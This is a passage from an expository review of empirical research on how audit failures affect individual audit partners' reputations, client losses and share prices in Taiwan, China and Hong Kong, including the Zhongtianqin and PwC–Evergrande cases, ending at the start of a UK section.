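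Chang, Choy and Duh (2020), in *The Effect of Audit Report Failures on Audit Partner Reputation*, compared missed bankruptcies with false alarms among Taiwanese public companies from 1998 to 2016. After a missed bankruptcy, a partner was more likely to lose clients unconnected to the bankruptcy, and her market share fell. They found neither effect after a false alarm.

This difference is reasonable up to a point. A partner who correctly puts the chance of bankruptcy at 30% and warns investors has made no mistake if the company survives, as it will seven times out of ten. The warning may even have helped the company survive by pushing managers to raise money or cut costs. A missed bankruptcy is probably stronger evidence of poor judgment, although some companies collapse with little notice.

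The asymmetry gives partners a reason to warn too often. Suppose a missed bankruptcy would cost a partner 300,000 in income from other clients. A warning would drive away the company that receives it, which is worth 30,000 to her if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. If b is the probability of bankruptcy, saying nothing costs her 300,000b on average, and warning costs her 30,000(1 − b). Warning is therefore cheaper for her when

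b > 30,000 ÷ 330,000 ≈ 9%.

If a false alarm also cost her 60,000 in income from other clients, the threshold would rise to 90,000 ÷ 390,000, or about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a partner who would lose no income from other clients over a false alarm would warn about companies that are very likely to survive, so investors would learn less from each warning.

A partner has much less incentive to warn about a valuable client. If the struggling company were worth 300,000 to her, the threshold for a warning would be a 50% chance of bankruptcy, even if other clients didn't penalize false alarms. She might then say nothing about a large company with a 40% chance of going bankrupt.

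Lawsuits should also encourage warnings, because investors in a bankrupt company usually have more to sue over than investors in one that survives. A partner who becomes more cautious after a lawsuit will miss fewer bankruptcies but raise more false alarms. If the lawsuit instead makes her a better judge of struggling companies, she should make both errors less often. Researchers can tell these two responses apart only by measuring both kinds of error before and after the lawsuit.

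Chang and colleagues describe clients as dismissing the partner after a missed bankruptcy, but as with restatements, the firm may have reassigned them.

If partners do fear for their reputations, those with more to lose should take more care. *Engagement partners participating in auditing standard setting and audit quality* (2017) compared members of Taiwan's Auditing Standards Committee with other partners. The members' clients made less use of discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that managers can most easily adjust through their estimates. These clients were also less likely to report very small profits, which can mean that managers have turned a small loss into a profit. The paper's preferred explanation is that committee members have more reputation to protect, but the committee may also attract careful auditors.

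### Whether investors blame the firm or the partner

Tseng used share prices to study three of Taiwan's largest audit failures, at the companies Procomp, Summit and Rebar. Other clients of the audit firms involved lost more value than the rest of the market, and so did other clients of the partners. These comparisons can't separate the partner's effect from the firm's, because every client of the partner is also a client of the firm.

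Liu (2004), whose study Tseng summarises, made the more useful comparison. In July 2001 Well-Phone Securities unexpectedly applied to suspend its business, and investors learned that it had long published misleading accounts despite clean audit opinions. Shares in the audit firm's remaining clients fell, and shares in the partners' other clients fell by more. Investors therefore seem to have blamed both the partners and the firm, but the partners more. Aobdia and Castellani (2024), in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, likewise report that investors in the United States combine partners' names with news of restatements to judge audit quality.

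Tseng found no significant difference between clients of the engagement partners and clients of the concurring partners, and suggests that investors treat the two signers alike because they carry the same liability. Investors may also not know which partner held which role. With only three scandals to study, Tseng could easily have missed a modest difference.

Companies that had been with the audit firm longer lost less value. Tseng takes this to mean their investors trusted the auditor more, but companies that keep the same auditor for many years may also be sounder. Either way, the losses fell on the shareholders of companies that had nothing to do with the scandal.

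## China after a signing auditor fails

Tseng had three scandals to study, but China has hundreds of known audit failures because the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) publishes its findings of accounting fraud. Researchers can look up which auditors signed the report on the false accounts, then follow those auditors' other clients and later careers.

The senior of the two signers, usually a partner, reviews the work and has the final say on difficult judgments. The junior signer runs the fieldwork and may be a manager. Researchers disagree about which of them to call the engagement partner, but the senior signer's responsibilities are closer to those of an engagement partner elsewhere. Most signers have few listed clients. The average was 2.8 in 2000 and 2.4 in 2012, according to Gul, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Stock Price Contagion Effects of Low-Quality Audits*.

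### Lawsuits against auditors

Auditors may be careful because they fear losing clients or because they fear lawsuits. In the United States these motives are hard to separate, because the largest audit firms have the most to lose from both. In China, investors long had little hope of collecting anything from an auditor. Gul and colleagues cite a 2003 review that found audit firms had paid nothing despite numerous investor lawsuits over frauds. If a Chinese auditor lost business after a failure in those years, lawsuits were unlikely to be the reason.

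That argument is weaker now. The D&O Diary's *First Ever Chinese Collective Investor Action Results in $385 Million Damages Verdict* (2021) explains that China's legislature revised the securities law in December 2019 to let a representative sue on behalf of many investors. The Supreme People's Court issued detailed rules in July 2020, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Under the special version of this procedure, a lawsuit covers every eligible investor who doesn't opt out.

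The first such case concerned Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a drugmaker that had falsified its accounts. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou awarded more than 50,000 investors 2.46 billion yuan, about $385 million. Caixin Global's *Kangmei Ordered to Pay $385 Million to Investors* (2021) reports that the court held Kangmei's audit firm and the partner Yang Wenwei each liable for 100% of the losses, and 13 of the company's executives liable for only part. Mak and Loo (2021) describe Yang's liability as joint and several, so investors can demand the whole sum from him alone. That sum is far more than any partner's future income, so a signer who seriously expects such a judgment will worry much more about it than about losing a few clients.

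The Kangmei judgment alone does not show that such lawsuits are common. Only government bodies can start a class action in China, according to ISS's *Landmark Ruling in Chinese Court to Benefit Investors*, and a government-affiliated investor centre brought the Kangmei case. *Staying or switching* (Zhang, Luo and Gao, 2025), which uses data up to 2023, still describes the risk of litigation as low. Studies whose data end before 2020 can largely ignore lawsuits, as the main ones on share prices and lost clients do, but studies of later failures will have to account for them.

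### Whether poor audits follow the auditor

Clients have a reason to avoid a failed auditor only if the failure is evidence about that person's other work. In *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors*, published in *The Accounting Review*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2017) found that Chinese auditors with a failed audit also did poorer work for other clients, both in the same year and over time. They found little sign of poor work among colleagues in the same office who had no failures of their own.

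According to Gul and colleagues, the study identified failures mainly from restatements, then judged the auditors' other work by abnormal accruals. Researchers used the same measure, under the name discretionary accruals, to judge members of Taiwan's standards committee.

The comparison with office colleagues is the most useful part, because if poor training or lax supervision had caused the failures, the colleagues' audits should have been poor too. Chi et al.'s Taiwanese study lacked this kind of test.

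Li and colleagues' results can't rule out an effect of the clients themselves, because abnormal accruals depend on a company's managers as well as its auditor. Gul, Lim and colleagues (2016) raise this objection in *The Price Contagion Effects of Financial Reporting Fraud and Reputational Losses*.

Li and colleagues found that the pattern was weaker among women, auditors with a master's degree and auditors with more experience. Chi and colleagues found that experienced Taiwanese partners were less likely to repeat a bad audit. One failure therefore seems to reveal less about an experienced auditor, and a client who drops every auditor after one failure will lose some good ones.

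### How investors react

In a 2019 article in *Auditing: A Journal of Practice & Theory*, Gul and colleagues examined 327 announcements between 1999 and 2012 that regulators had sanctioned a Chinese company for accounting fraud. They counted an auditor as failed if he or she had signed the company's audit report during the fraud, whether or not the regulator also punished the auditor. They then tracked the share prices of that auditor's other clients, none of which was accused of fraud.

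The table gives average returns after subtracting the market's movement. Both periods begin two trading days before the announcement.

| Companies | Observations | To two days after | To 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clients of the failed auditor | 2,421 | −0.56% | −1.07% |
| Clients of other auditors in the same office | 8,185 | −0.12% | −0.94% |
| Clients of the same firm's other offices | 7,343 | −0.08% | −0.56% |
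| Clients of other firms, in the fraudulent company's industry | 14,756 | −0.23% | −1.17% |

After accounting for company size, debt, profitability and other differences, Gul and colleagues estimate that the failed auditor's other clients lost 0.5 percentage points more than comparison companies over the five days. For a company worth 10 billion yuan, that is 50 million yuan. They also call the gap a 33% reduction relative to the average return, but they divided 0.5 by 1.5, and the average in their own data is −0.15%, so the gap is more than three times the size of the average. Because the average is so close to zero, the 0.5 points are easier to interpret than either ratio.

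The evidence that the loss lasts is much weaker than the evidence of an immediate fall. Ten days after the announcement, the simple difference between the auditor's clients and companies with no connection to the auditor was too small to distinguish from chance, although the 2016 working paper still found a difference over roughly that period after accounting for other influences. By thirty days, the unconnected companies' shares had fallen slightly further than the clients' shares. Longer periods include more unrelated news, which could hide a real loss.

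The table suggests that investors blamed the individual auditor more than the office, since clients of the auditor's office colleagues lost little in the first few days. The 2016 working paper tested the auditor, office and firm effects together and found that only the auditor's remained. It concluded that the office effect in earlier research was mainly an effect of individual auditors. The published article withdrew that conclusion and said its design couldn't establish whether the office had a separate effect. The clients of other firms are also an imperfect benchmark, because they share an industry with the fraudulent company and investors may have doubted their accounts too.

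The auditor's other clients had an extra loss of about 0.2 points if the auditor had issued a modified opinion on the fraudulent company, meaning one that contains a reservation or draws attention to a problem, and about 0.7 points if not. The extra loss was also about 0.7 points if the auditor came from one of the ten largest firms, compared with about 0.3 otherwise. A strong brand didn't protect the individual, perhaps because investors had expected more from a large firm.

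Clients' share prices fell whether the failed auditor was their senior or junior signer. They fell less if the client had already moved to a different auditor by the year before the announcement. The failed auditor's signature was still on those clients' old accounts, so investors seem to have cared about who was checking the books at the time of the announcement. That gives companies a financial reason to change signers, even if their managers are satisfied with the audit.

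Frauds came to light after 1.9 years on average. That is much shorter than the five-year delay that more than halved a partner's reputational bond in the earlier invented example, but the average includes only frauds that regulators caught.

The share prices may partly reflect doubts about the companies themselves rather than about their auditor. If weak companies tend to hire the same signing auditors, news of one client's fraud could lead investors to value the auditor's other clients less, even if those clients' accounts are perfectly reliable. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

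### How many clients a failed auditor loses

The evidence on lost clients comes from the 2016 working paper. The published version focused on share prices, so the client results deserve somewhat less confidence.

Gul and colleagues compared each partner's clients in the year of a fraud announcement with that partner's clients a year later, using 11,378 partner-year observations. The number of clients grew 11.7% less for failed partners than for others, which presumably means 11.7 percentage points, since the measure was already a percentage change. Failed partners lost more existing clients and won fewer new ones. The results were similar when the researchers measured market share by client size or audit fees.

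A shortfall of 11.7 points is about 0.28 of a client for a partner with 2.4 clients, or roughly one client for every three or four failed partners. Chi and colleagues' one-year estimate for Taiwan was larger, and the loss there kept growing for three years. The Chinese estimate uses a different kind of failure and covers only one year, so it may miss a slower decline.

A second test examined whether companies replaced their signers. In an average year, 35.6% of companies replaced their senior signer, and a senior signer who had failed was 5.57 percentage points more likely to be replaced. China generally requires signers to leave a client after five years, but the result held after excluding clients whose senior signer had reached the final year. Junior signers who had failed were not significantly more likely to be replaced, even though investors had reacted to failures by both.

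More than a third of senior signers in China change each year anyway, so a signer doesn't keep any one client for long. The signer can therefore lose only so much income when a client leaves early, unless the failure also makes it harder to find the next client.

### Which colleagues suffer

In Basu and Shekhar's toy model, colleagues have a reason to report a bad auditor only if they suffer for that auditor's failures. The 2016 working paper found no significant rise in replacements among other partners in the same office or firm, which suggests that naming individual auditors removes this reason.

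In *The contagion reputational effects of failed individual audit partners* (*Auditing: A Journal of Practice & Theory*, 2023), Gul, Lim and colleagues found an important exception, also in China. A failed partner's colleagues who had no failures of their own lost market share if they lacked a track record for clients to judge, or if they had worked in a team with that partner.

A colleague who has worked with the failed partner is also more likely to have seen the bad work. If clients penalise that colleague, publishing names still gives some of the people best placed to speak up a reason to do so. The toy model leaves this out because its customers judge each named worker only by that worker's own record. In China, investors and clients can see from old audit reports who signed together, and can judge an auditor partly by who they signed with.

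That penalty may still fall on people who did nothing wrong. A young auditor usually can't choose a senior co-signer and hasn't had time to build the record that protects older colleagues. But teammates may also share bad habits, in which case clients are right to be wary. When a scandal destroys the whole firm, even a partner who had no part in it may lose clients. *Reputational Implications for Partners after a Major Audit Failure*, by He, Rui and Pittman, found this after the collapse of Zhongtianqin, once China's largest audit firm.

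### Why companies stay with a penalised firm

Zhang, Luo and Gao's study in the *International Review of Economics and Finance* found that 89% of listed Chinese companies stayed with their audit firm after the regulator penalised it between 2008 and 2023. The 11% that left can't all have been reacting to the penalty, since in any year some companies change auditors regardless of penalties.

Zhang and colleagues found that companies were more likely to leave their audit firm if they wanted to raise money or had a good reputation of their own to protect. State-owned companies and those with close ties to the audit firm were more likely to stay. Among other companies, heavier penalties led to more departures. The researchers think many Chinese companies care more about low fees and a familiar auditor than about audit quality, and they point out that penalized audit firms rarely lose their licences.

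The accounts of companies that kept the auditor became less informative and less cautious, according to the study. Keeping the auditor may have caused this, but managers who wanted a lenient audit also had more reason to stay.

These figures describe audit firms and are weak evidence about individual auditors. A company can keep its audit firm and ask for a different signer, or the firm can offer one first. A penalised firm may therefore retain nearly all its clients while the auditor who signed the bad report loses several of them. However, Zhang and colleagues treat personal relationships between signing auditors and clients as one reason clients stay, so a firm that removes a disgraced signer may weaken the relationship that was keeping the client.

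### What audit firms do to their signers

*Auditors Under Fire* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Journal of Accounting Research*) found that Chinese auditors were likely to lose the right to sign for public companies after a client restated its accounts. This penalty is much worse for an auditor than losing one client. An auditor could avoid it by issuing a modified opinion beforehand that warned of the possible misstatement.

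An earlier version of *Auditors under Fire* reports that some of these auditors moved down to auditing private companies and others left the firm. Firms were more likely to penalise an auditor who had failed to warn of a restatement if the firm was larger or the client was important.

The earlier version also found that firms penalised auditors for false alarms, meaning modified opinions on accounts that contained no misstatement. Smaller firms and firms in more competitive markets were more likely to do this, perhaps because they have good reason to fear losing an offended client. In Taiwan, by contrast, Chang and colleagues found no loss of clients after false alarms about bankruptcy. The Chinese result deserves less weight because the published summary doesn't repeat it. If it is right, some firm discipline discourages auditors from giving warnings that investors need.

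On balance, disciplining auditors seems to have helped the firms. Chen and colleagues report that firms which disciplined their auditors after restatements had a larger fall in the rate of restatements and a larger gain in market share than firms which didn't. Share prices also responded more strongly to the earnings of these firms' clients afterwards, a sign of greater trust. Firms that punish auditors may also be tightening their reviews and turning away bad clients, which could account for part of the improvement.

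This evidence gives some support to the large US firms' claim that firms already police their partners. It also shows that a firm's reputation and an individual's can work together. The firm wants to keep its clients' trust, so it ends the signing career of an auditor who has damaged it. The firm would know who signed the audit even if the name weren't published. But publication lets clients and investors see whether that person is still signing, which may be why discipline restores their confidence.

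### Whether the sanction itself drives clients away

A banned auditor loses clients no matter what those clients think of the work, and an investigation might take up so much of an auditor's time that the firm has to reassign clients. The Chinese data allow a rough check on how much of the client loss comes from bans.

Bans explain at most a minority of the market share that failed partners lost. The 2016 working paper's test of market share included 460 observations of failed partners. By the authors' count, the regulator had barred the partner from auditing in the following year in only 20 of them. If all 20 lost every client, the average change for the group would fall by about 4 percentage points, but the measured shortfall was 11.7 points. The main test also left out partners who signed no audits in the following year, and the result held when the researchers left out only those under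 a ban.

Share prices are also evidence against the rival explanation. The regulator sanctioned individual auditors in only 53 of the 327 cases, and Gul and colleagues found no significant difference in price falls between clients of sanctioned and unsanctioned auditors. Investors seem to have reacted to the fraud and the auditor's connection with it, whether or not an official penalty followed.

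Si's 2017 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, *Does the Audit Reputation Matter?*, studied auditors whom Chinese regulators had sanctioned. Companies were more likely to drop both the sanctioned auditor and the auditor's firm, and more likely still when the media had covered the sanction and the fraud. A ban has the same legal force whether or not a newspaper reports it, so the effect of publicity suggests that companies were responding to reputation. But journalists tend to cover the worst frauds, which may also bring the heaviest sanctions.

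Less formal burdens are harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies hoping to raise money avoid penalised firms partly to satisfy the regulator. A finance director could think highly of an auditor and still choose another to avoid extra questions about a share issue. The auditor loses the income whatever the client's reason, so the threat still encourages care. But the threat comes from the regulator's attention, and would probably shrink if the regulator lost interest.

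As in Taiwan, the records don't show whether clients left failed partners or firms assigned them fewer clients. Gul and colleagues count both as a loss of reputation. That is reasonable for measuring what the partner loses, but less helpful for deciding whether to publish names, because a firm can reassign an auditor whether or not names are published. The fall in share prices is better evidence for publication, since investors had to identify the auditor before they could react.

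### Naming signers before the vote

Until 2020, a Chinese company announcing its choice of audit firm for the coming year named only the firm. Shareholders didn't learn who had signed the audit until the annual report came out months later. Since 1 March 2020, the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges have required the announcement to name the proposed signers and the quality control reviewer, who doesn't sign the report. The company must also describe their years in practice and main previous audits, and publish all this before shareholders vote on the appointment.

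The vote is close to a formality because a few large shareholders control many Chinese companies, and shareholders almost never reject the proposed firm. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) argues that this concentration of ownership is still the main cause of corporate misconduct. A controlling shareholder who is hiding something doesn't want a careful auditor, so better information about signing auditors may be more useful to investors who can sell their shares than to those who want to vote against the appointment.

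*The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure* measured how share prices responded to the announcements, using 8,941 observations from 2020 to 2024. Returns over the announcement day and the next trading day were about 0.16 to 0.17 percentage points higher than on ordinary days. Announcements from 2010 to 2019, which didn't name the signers, had no significant effect.

Investors responded most to experience, which they could read directly in the announcement. Returns were about 0.3 points higher when the two signers had long experience on average, compared with about 0.1 points for less experienced pairs. The senior signer's experience accounted for this difference. Investors didn't respond significantly more when the junior signer was experienced.

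Past failures made less difference. Returns were about 0.2 points higher than on ordinary days if neither signer had a client that had restated its accounts in the previous three years, but there was no significant response if at least one did. The gap between these groups was statistically significant under only one of the study's two ways of calculating returns. Investors didn't distinguish between signers by how much their previous clients had managed earnings, which takes expert analysis to estimate.

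The study attributes this pattern to how hard the information is to find. Experience is printed in the announcement, restatements require a search, and earnings management requires a statistical model. That explanation fits the pattern, but it doesn't explain why the average response was positive. If investors were only learning whether a company had chosen a good or a bad auditor, the good and bad news should roughly cancel out. Perhaps they value knowing the name in advance, whoever it is. They may also have been responding to something else that changed after 2020, which the study can't rule out because its comparison with earlier years includes no companies exempt from the new rule.

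Length of practice is a poor substitute for a record of good audits, because an auditor gains experience even in years when an audit fails. If the exchanges added each signer's past restatements to the announcement, researchers could find out whether investors had ignored these failures because they were hard to find or because investors didn't care about them.

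## China when a whole firm is disgraced

In most of the Chinese cases so far, the audit firm survived, and the failed auditor's colleagues kept their jobs and the firm's name. When a firm collapses, all its clients need a new auditor at about the same time, and partners who had nothing to do with the failure must find work without that name. The collapse should do these partners little lasting harm if clients and employers judge them by their own records, but they will lose business if clients and employers relied mainly on the firm's reputation.

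### The fall of Zhongtianqin

In 2000 Zhongtianqin had 57 listed clients, more than any other audit firm in China. In August 2001 the financial magazine Caijing alleged that one of these clients, Yinguangxia, had exaggerated its revenue by a billion yuan. The securities regulator soon confirmed that the company had overstated its profits by 745 million yuan over two years, using forged contracts, invoices and export documents. The Ministry of Finance revoked the licences of the two partners who had signed the audit report and suspended Zhongtianqin's licence. The firm did not survive, but its other partners kept their licences and could work elsewhere.

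The 2016 study of those partners by He and colleagues is older than most of the evidence on individual auditors, and its main data end in 2009. It is still a useful baseline, partly because lawsuits against Chinese auditors almost never succeeded in those years.

The study counts 17 of the firm's 19 partners as uninvolved, which means only that regulators didn't punish them. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 17 may deserve blame for failing to supervise the two signers or to build proper quality control. The comparison group is 138 partners at eight other large audit firms.

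Two firms, Zhongtian and Tianqin, merged in 2000 to form Zhongtianqin. They kept separate staff and offices and numbered their audit reports differently. Zhongtian had always audited Yinguangxia. The table gives yearly averages calculated from the study's totals.

| | Uninvolved partners from Zhongtian | Uninvolved partners from Tianqin | Partners at eight other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners in 2000 | 6 | 11 | 138 |
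| Still auditing listed companies in 2009 | 0 | 5 | 69 |
| Listed clients per year, 1996–2000 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 190.4 |
| Listed clients per year, 2002–2009 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 250.3 |
| Change | −82% | −33% | +31% |

The Tianqin partners' average number of clients per year fell by about a third. He and colleagues describe the partners' clients as increasing slightly, from 75 to 81, but the first total covers five years and the second covers eight. When they divided each client among the auditors who signed its report, the yearly average fell by 89% for the Zhongtian partners, 52% for the Tianqin partners and 6% for the comparison group.

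The sample is small. By 2009, 5 of the 17 uninvolved partners (29%) were still auditing listed companies, compared with half of the comparison group. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The study's own tests give much stronger results, partly because they count the same partner again each year.

The 12 partners who no longer audited listed companies had mostly moved down in the profession. Only two had left it, so a researcher who treated every missing name as a departure from the profession would have been wrong about the other ten. Those ten had joined firms without a licence to audit listed companies, or worked at licensed firms but had no listed clients. None of the 12 became an executive at a listed company, while two partners from the comparison group became finance directors.

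Partners who kept signing for listed companies had almost as many clients as before, about 2.2 each, down from 2.5. Most of the lost business therefore came from partners who stopped signing for listed companies.

The remaining partners also charged about 10% less per audit than the comparison partners did for similar clients. The discount was about 17% for former Zhongtian partners, though the statistical support for this figure was weaker. For former Tianqin partners, the discount was too small to distinguish from zero. Chinese companies began disclosing audit fees only in 2001, so nobody can check whether these partners had always charged less.

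Investors seemed to lose trust too. Before the scandal, the share prices of the 17 partners' clients responded clearly to unexpected profits, with an earnings response coefficient of 0.31. Afterwards the coefficient was −0.09. In the comparison group it fell from 0.12 to 0.03. The drop was larger for the former Zhongtianqin partners' clients, but their coefficient had also started higher, and both groups ended close to zero. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant when He and colleagues measured share prices over three days, but not over seven.

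### A lost reputation or a lost employer

Most of the comparison partners could stay at their firms, while every Zhongtianqin partner had to find a new one. A partner who is forced to move can lose clients even if nobody blames her. The new firm may already have partners for its best clients, and it takes time to become a signing auditor there. Only two of the former Zhongtianqin partners became signing auditors at their new firms in 2001. The forced move could also explain why the former partners were less likely to work at large firms (half of the yearly observations, compared with three quarters for the comparison group).

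Comparing the two branches avoids much of this problem, because partners from both lost their employer. Former Zhongtian partners still did far worse. Among partners who kept auditing listed companies, those from Zhongtian were at large firms in only 3 of 13 yearly observations, compared with 22 of 37 for those from Tianqin. Being close to the failed audit evidently did damage beyond the disruption of moving. But there were only six uninvolved Zhongtian partners. Tianqin had also been an independent firm until the year before, so its partners may have found it easier to move together and keep their clients.

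He and colleagues conclude that partners share a reputation and so have a reason to monitor one another. China already published signers' names, so naming partners hadn't removed that reason as completely as Basu and Shekhar's toy model predicts. The evidence for a shared reputation is strong within the responsible branch, but in the other branch the effect of a shared reputation is harder to separate from the harm from losing a job.

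### When a good record helps

Two more Chinese audit firms, Ruihua and Zhengzhong Zhujiang, collapsed in 2019. In *Does audit quality affect auditors' career development?* (*Managerial Auditing Journal*, 2024), Chen, Feng and colleagues compared auditors from these firms with one another. They found that auditors who had done better audits before the collapse had better careers after it. These auditors also kept more of their clients and earned higher fees.

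This is compatible with the Zhongtianqin result because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a collapse partners with strong records keep 60% of their clients and those with weak records keep 20%, while partners at other firms keep 90%. The average partner from the collapsed firm does much worse than partners elsewhere, as He and colleagues found. A partner's own record still makes a large difference to how much she loses, as in the 2024 study.

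Chen, Feng and colleagues found that a good record did not help auditors from branches that regulators had sanctioned, or auditors who had previously had clients guilty of misconduct. The first exception fits what happened to the Zhongtian partners. A clean record is mostly an absence of known failures, and when an office has been approving false accounts, clients can't easily tell a careful auditor there from one whose failures haven't come to light yet.

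Clients may also have been right to worry about how uninvolved auditors would behave afterwards. *Belief in a Just World* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) followed uninvolved signing auditors from the same two firms (it calls Zhengzhong Zhujiang by its English name, GP). After the collapse, these auditors put in less effort, tolerated more earnings management and fraud, and issued fewer modified opinions. The paper attributes this to anger at an undeserved setback and the work of settling in at a new employer. A third possibility is that they had less future income to protect.

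### The penalties over Evergrande

Evergrande, one of China's largest property developers, defaulted in 2021 with roughly $300 billion in liabilities. Its auditors belonged to PwC, a global network of legally separate firms that share a brand. PwC Zhong Tian audited Hengda Real Estate, Evergrande's main subsidiary in mainland China, and PwC Hong Kong audited the whole group.

Mainland regulators announced their penalties on 13 September 2024. They found that PwC Zhong Tian and its Guangzhou branch had known of major misstatements in Hengda's accounts and issued false audit reports for 2018 to 2020, according to a law firm's summary of the two decisions, Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Chinese Ministry of Finance and China Securities Regulatory Commission Issue Administrative Penalties* (2024). The finance ministry suspended the firm's business for six months and closed the branch. The two regulators'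 fines and confiscations totaled 441 million yuan, about $62 million. Of that, the CSRC confiscated 27.74 million yuan of revenue from the case and fined the firm 297 million, almost 11 times as much, according to TMTPost's *China Slaps PwC with Record Fines and Six-Month Suspension Over Evergrande Fraud*.

The ministry also revoked the accounting certificates of the four accountants who had signed the audit reports and, according to the law firm, of seven others who had taken part in the work. PwC China (2024) said that the people regulators had strongly reprimanded over the audit no longer worked there. It attributed the misconduct to "a very small number of engagement team members" among 18,000 professionals. PwC had an obvious interest in blaming those individuals rather than the firm.

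Hong Kong's audit regulator, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council, was more critical of the firm. In its decision of 23 April, the AFRC (2026) called the weaknesses in the office that did much of the work "systemic and pervasive". The audit team had let Evergrande's managers replace building sites they didn't want inspected with others. It had also seen on its own visits that properties were still under construction, yet accepted records describing them as finished.

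The AFRC fined PwC Hong Kong HK$300 million and two former partners HK$5 million each. Cheung Siu Cheong had been the engagement quality reviewer, and Chow Sai Keung had been responsible for the firm's quality control system. Their job was to check the audit, and the AFRC punished them while its case against the engagement partner, who led the audit, was still open. Such penalties could offset the weak incentive that reviewers have in Basu and Shekhar's model.

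More than 80% of the engagement partner's revenue came from Evergrande and its subsidiaries, and the office judged its partners heavily on revenue. This is close to the worst case for a reputational bond, because refusing to approve the accounts could have cost the partner most of that revenue, while keeping the trust of all other clients protected less than a fifth of it.

### Client departures and investors' trust

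PwC was already losing clients before the mainland penalties, according to ABC News' *China hands PwC a 6-month ban and fine*, and more left afterwards. WTOP News' *Hong Kong regulators fine PwC $166M over China Evergrande audit* (2026), an Associated Press report, says PwC lost dozens of clients and many staff in all. City AM's *Regulator fines PwC £95m over Chinese Evergrande audit* says at least ten partners left after the mainland ban.

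Some clients had little choice but to leave, because the suspension ran until mid-March 2025 and Chinese listed companies need a finished audit report by the end of April. A company that stayed would have left its auditor about six weeks to finish the job. Clients that left before the ban may also have been concerned about regulators. According to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2024), regulators had told state-owned and mainland-listed companies in 2023 to be "extremely cautious" about hiring auditors penalised in the previous three years. A state-owned company that expected PwC to be punished therefore had a reason to leave early even if it thought its own audit was excellent.

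The effect of the later Hong Kong penalty is easier to separate from the effect of a lost reputation. For six months the firm couldn't take on listed companies or other public interest entities as new clients, but it could keep auditing the ones it already had, so any that left during the ban did so by choice.

Share prices avoid part of this difficulty. Lu, Sun and Huang studied the share prices of PwC's mainland-listed clients at several points in the scandal. When Evergrande defaulted in 2021, their shares didn't move significantly. When evidence of PwC's negligence emerged later, they fell further than those of companies audited by the other three of the Big Four, the largest global accounting networks. Investors seem to have accepted that an auditor's client can go bankrupt without the auditor being at fault, and to have reacted once they learned that PwC was at fault.

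Companies audited by the other Big Four firms also lost value, so comparing them with PwC's clients understates the full effect. Investors also responded less to the earnings that PwC's clients reported. Newly listed companies lost the cheaper financing that a Big Four auditor usually brings.

Clients of the Guangzhou office lost the most, and clients of nearby offices lost more than clients of distant ones. Lu and colleagues see this as damage to the office's reputation as well as the brand's. Some of it could be damage to the reputations of individual signers, whose other clients were presumably in the same region. Gul and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of damage for ordinary frauds. Doing so here would require comparing the four signers' other clients with the rest of the Guangzhou office's clients.

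### The bill for the other partners

Partners own their firm, so they can lose money over a colleague's audit even if every client still trusts them. Under a settlement with Hong Kong's securities regulator, PwC Hong Kong agreed to set aside HK$1 billion for Evergrande's minority shareholders without admitting liability. A few weeks later, its partners learned that they would miss large payouts because the firm was keeping the money from an earlier business sale (Umesh, *PwC Hong Kong partners to miss payouts after Evergrande-linked sanction*, 2026). *China Evergrande's liquidation prompts some PwC partners to shield assets, contemplate divorce* (Accounting Today, 2026) reported that some partners were trying to protect their personal assets.

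To recover money for creditors, Evergrande's liquidators are suing PwC Zhong Tian and PwC Hong Kong for about 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), roughly 130 times the mainland penalties. In June 2026 they also asked a court to cancel the shareholder settlement, according to Accounting Today's *Evergrande liquidators seek to quash regulator's PwC HK deal* (2026).

On 26 August 2026 a Hong Kong judge refused to remove PwC International, the British company that coordinates the network, from the lawsuit. The liquidators want it to share responsibility for about 38.1 billion yuan of the claim. PwC International had no contract with Evergrande and earned nothing from the audits, but the liquidators argue that it managed the PwC brand, set standards for member firms, and could intervene in their management (National Business Daily, 2026). China Economic Review's *PwC to face trial relating to Evergrande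 collapse* (2026) reports the judge as saying that PwC International "did owe a duty of care". According to the more careful account in National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, he found the argument strong enough to go to trial but didn't decide whether the company was liable. A spokesperson told the newspaper that PwC's network disagrees with the ruling and is considering its legal options.

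These losses give partners a reason to monitor one another regardless of what clients know about individual partners. But the losses are mostly legal and regulatory costs, not lost reputation.

### How the loss was divided

In both scandals the signers lost the right to practise, so nobody can measure how many clients would have left them by choice. The measurable damage to reputation fell on other people and on the firm, and was heaviest near the failed audit. After Zhongtianqin, colleagues in the responsible branch lost most of their listed clients, and those in the other branch lost fewer. For PwC, the available evidence covers clients' share prices, and nobody has yet published a comparable count for uninvolved partners. An auditor's personal record therefore seems to keep only part of its value when the firm is disgraced, and the least for those who worked beside the auditors at fault.

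These cases probably exaggerate how much colleagues lose in a typical failure. Most audit firms survive a scandal and keep most of their clients, as Zhang and colleagues found in China. CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?* describes research in which about 90% of US-listed companies stayed with the audit office involved. In ordinary Chinese cases, Li and colleagues found little sign that the failed auditor's office colleagues also did poor audits, so clients have less reason to avoid them.

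Partners who find new posts are also a selected group. The Zhongtianqin results on fees and investors' trust cover only the partners who went on auditing listed companies, and no uninvolved Zhongtian partner was still doing so by 2009. If employers hired the partners with the best reputations, the 10% fee discount understates what the average partner lost. It would overstate the loss if the best partners had left for better jobs, but the study found no sign that they had.

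## United Kingdom, where partners sign and are sanctioned by name

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, fined individual audit partners 21 times and audit firms 20 times in the three years to March 2026, according to its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026*. A UK partner whose audit fails therefore has good reason to fear the regulator, but it is harder to tell whether she also has reason to fear losing clients.

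The *Companies Act 2006* requires a partner to sign each audit report personally, on behalf of the firm, for private companies as well as listed ones, so partners sign many reports that no outside investor will read. In 2020 one partner at King & King, a firm that had six partners in 2018, signed 63 reports for companies linked to a single business alliance.

### What changed when partners began to sign

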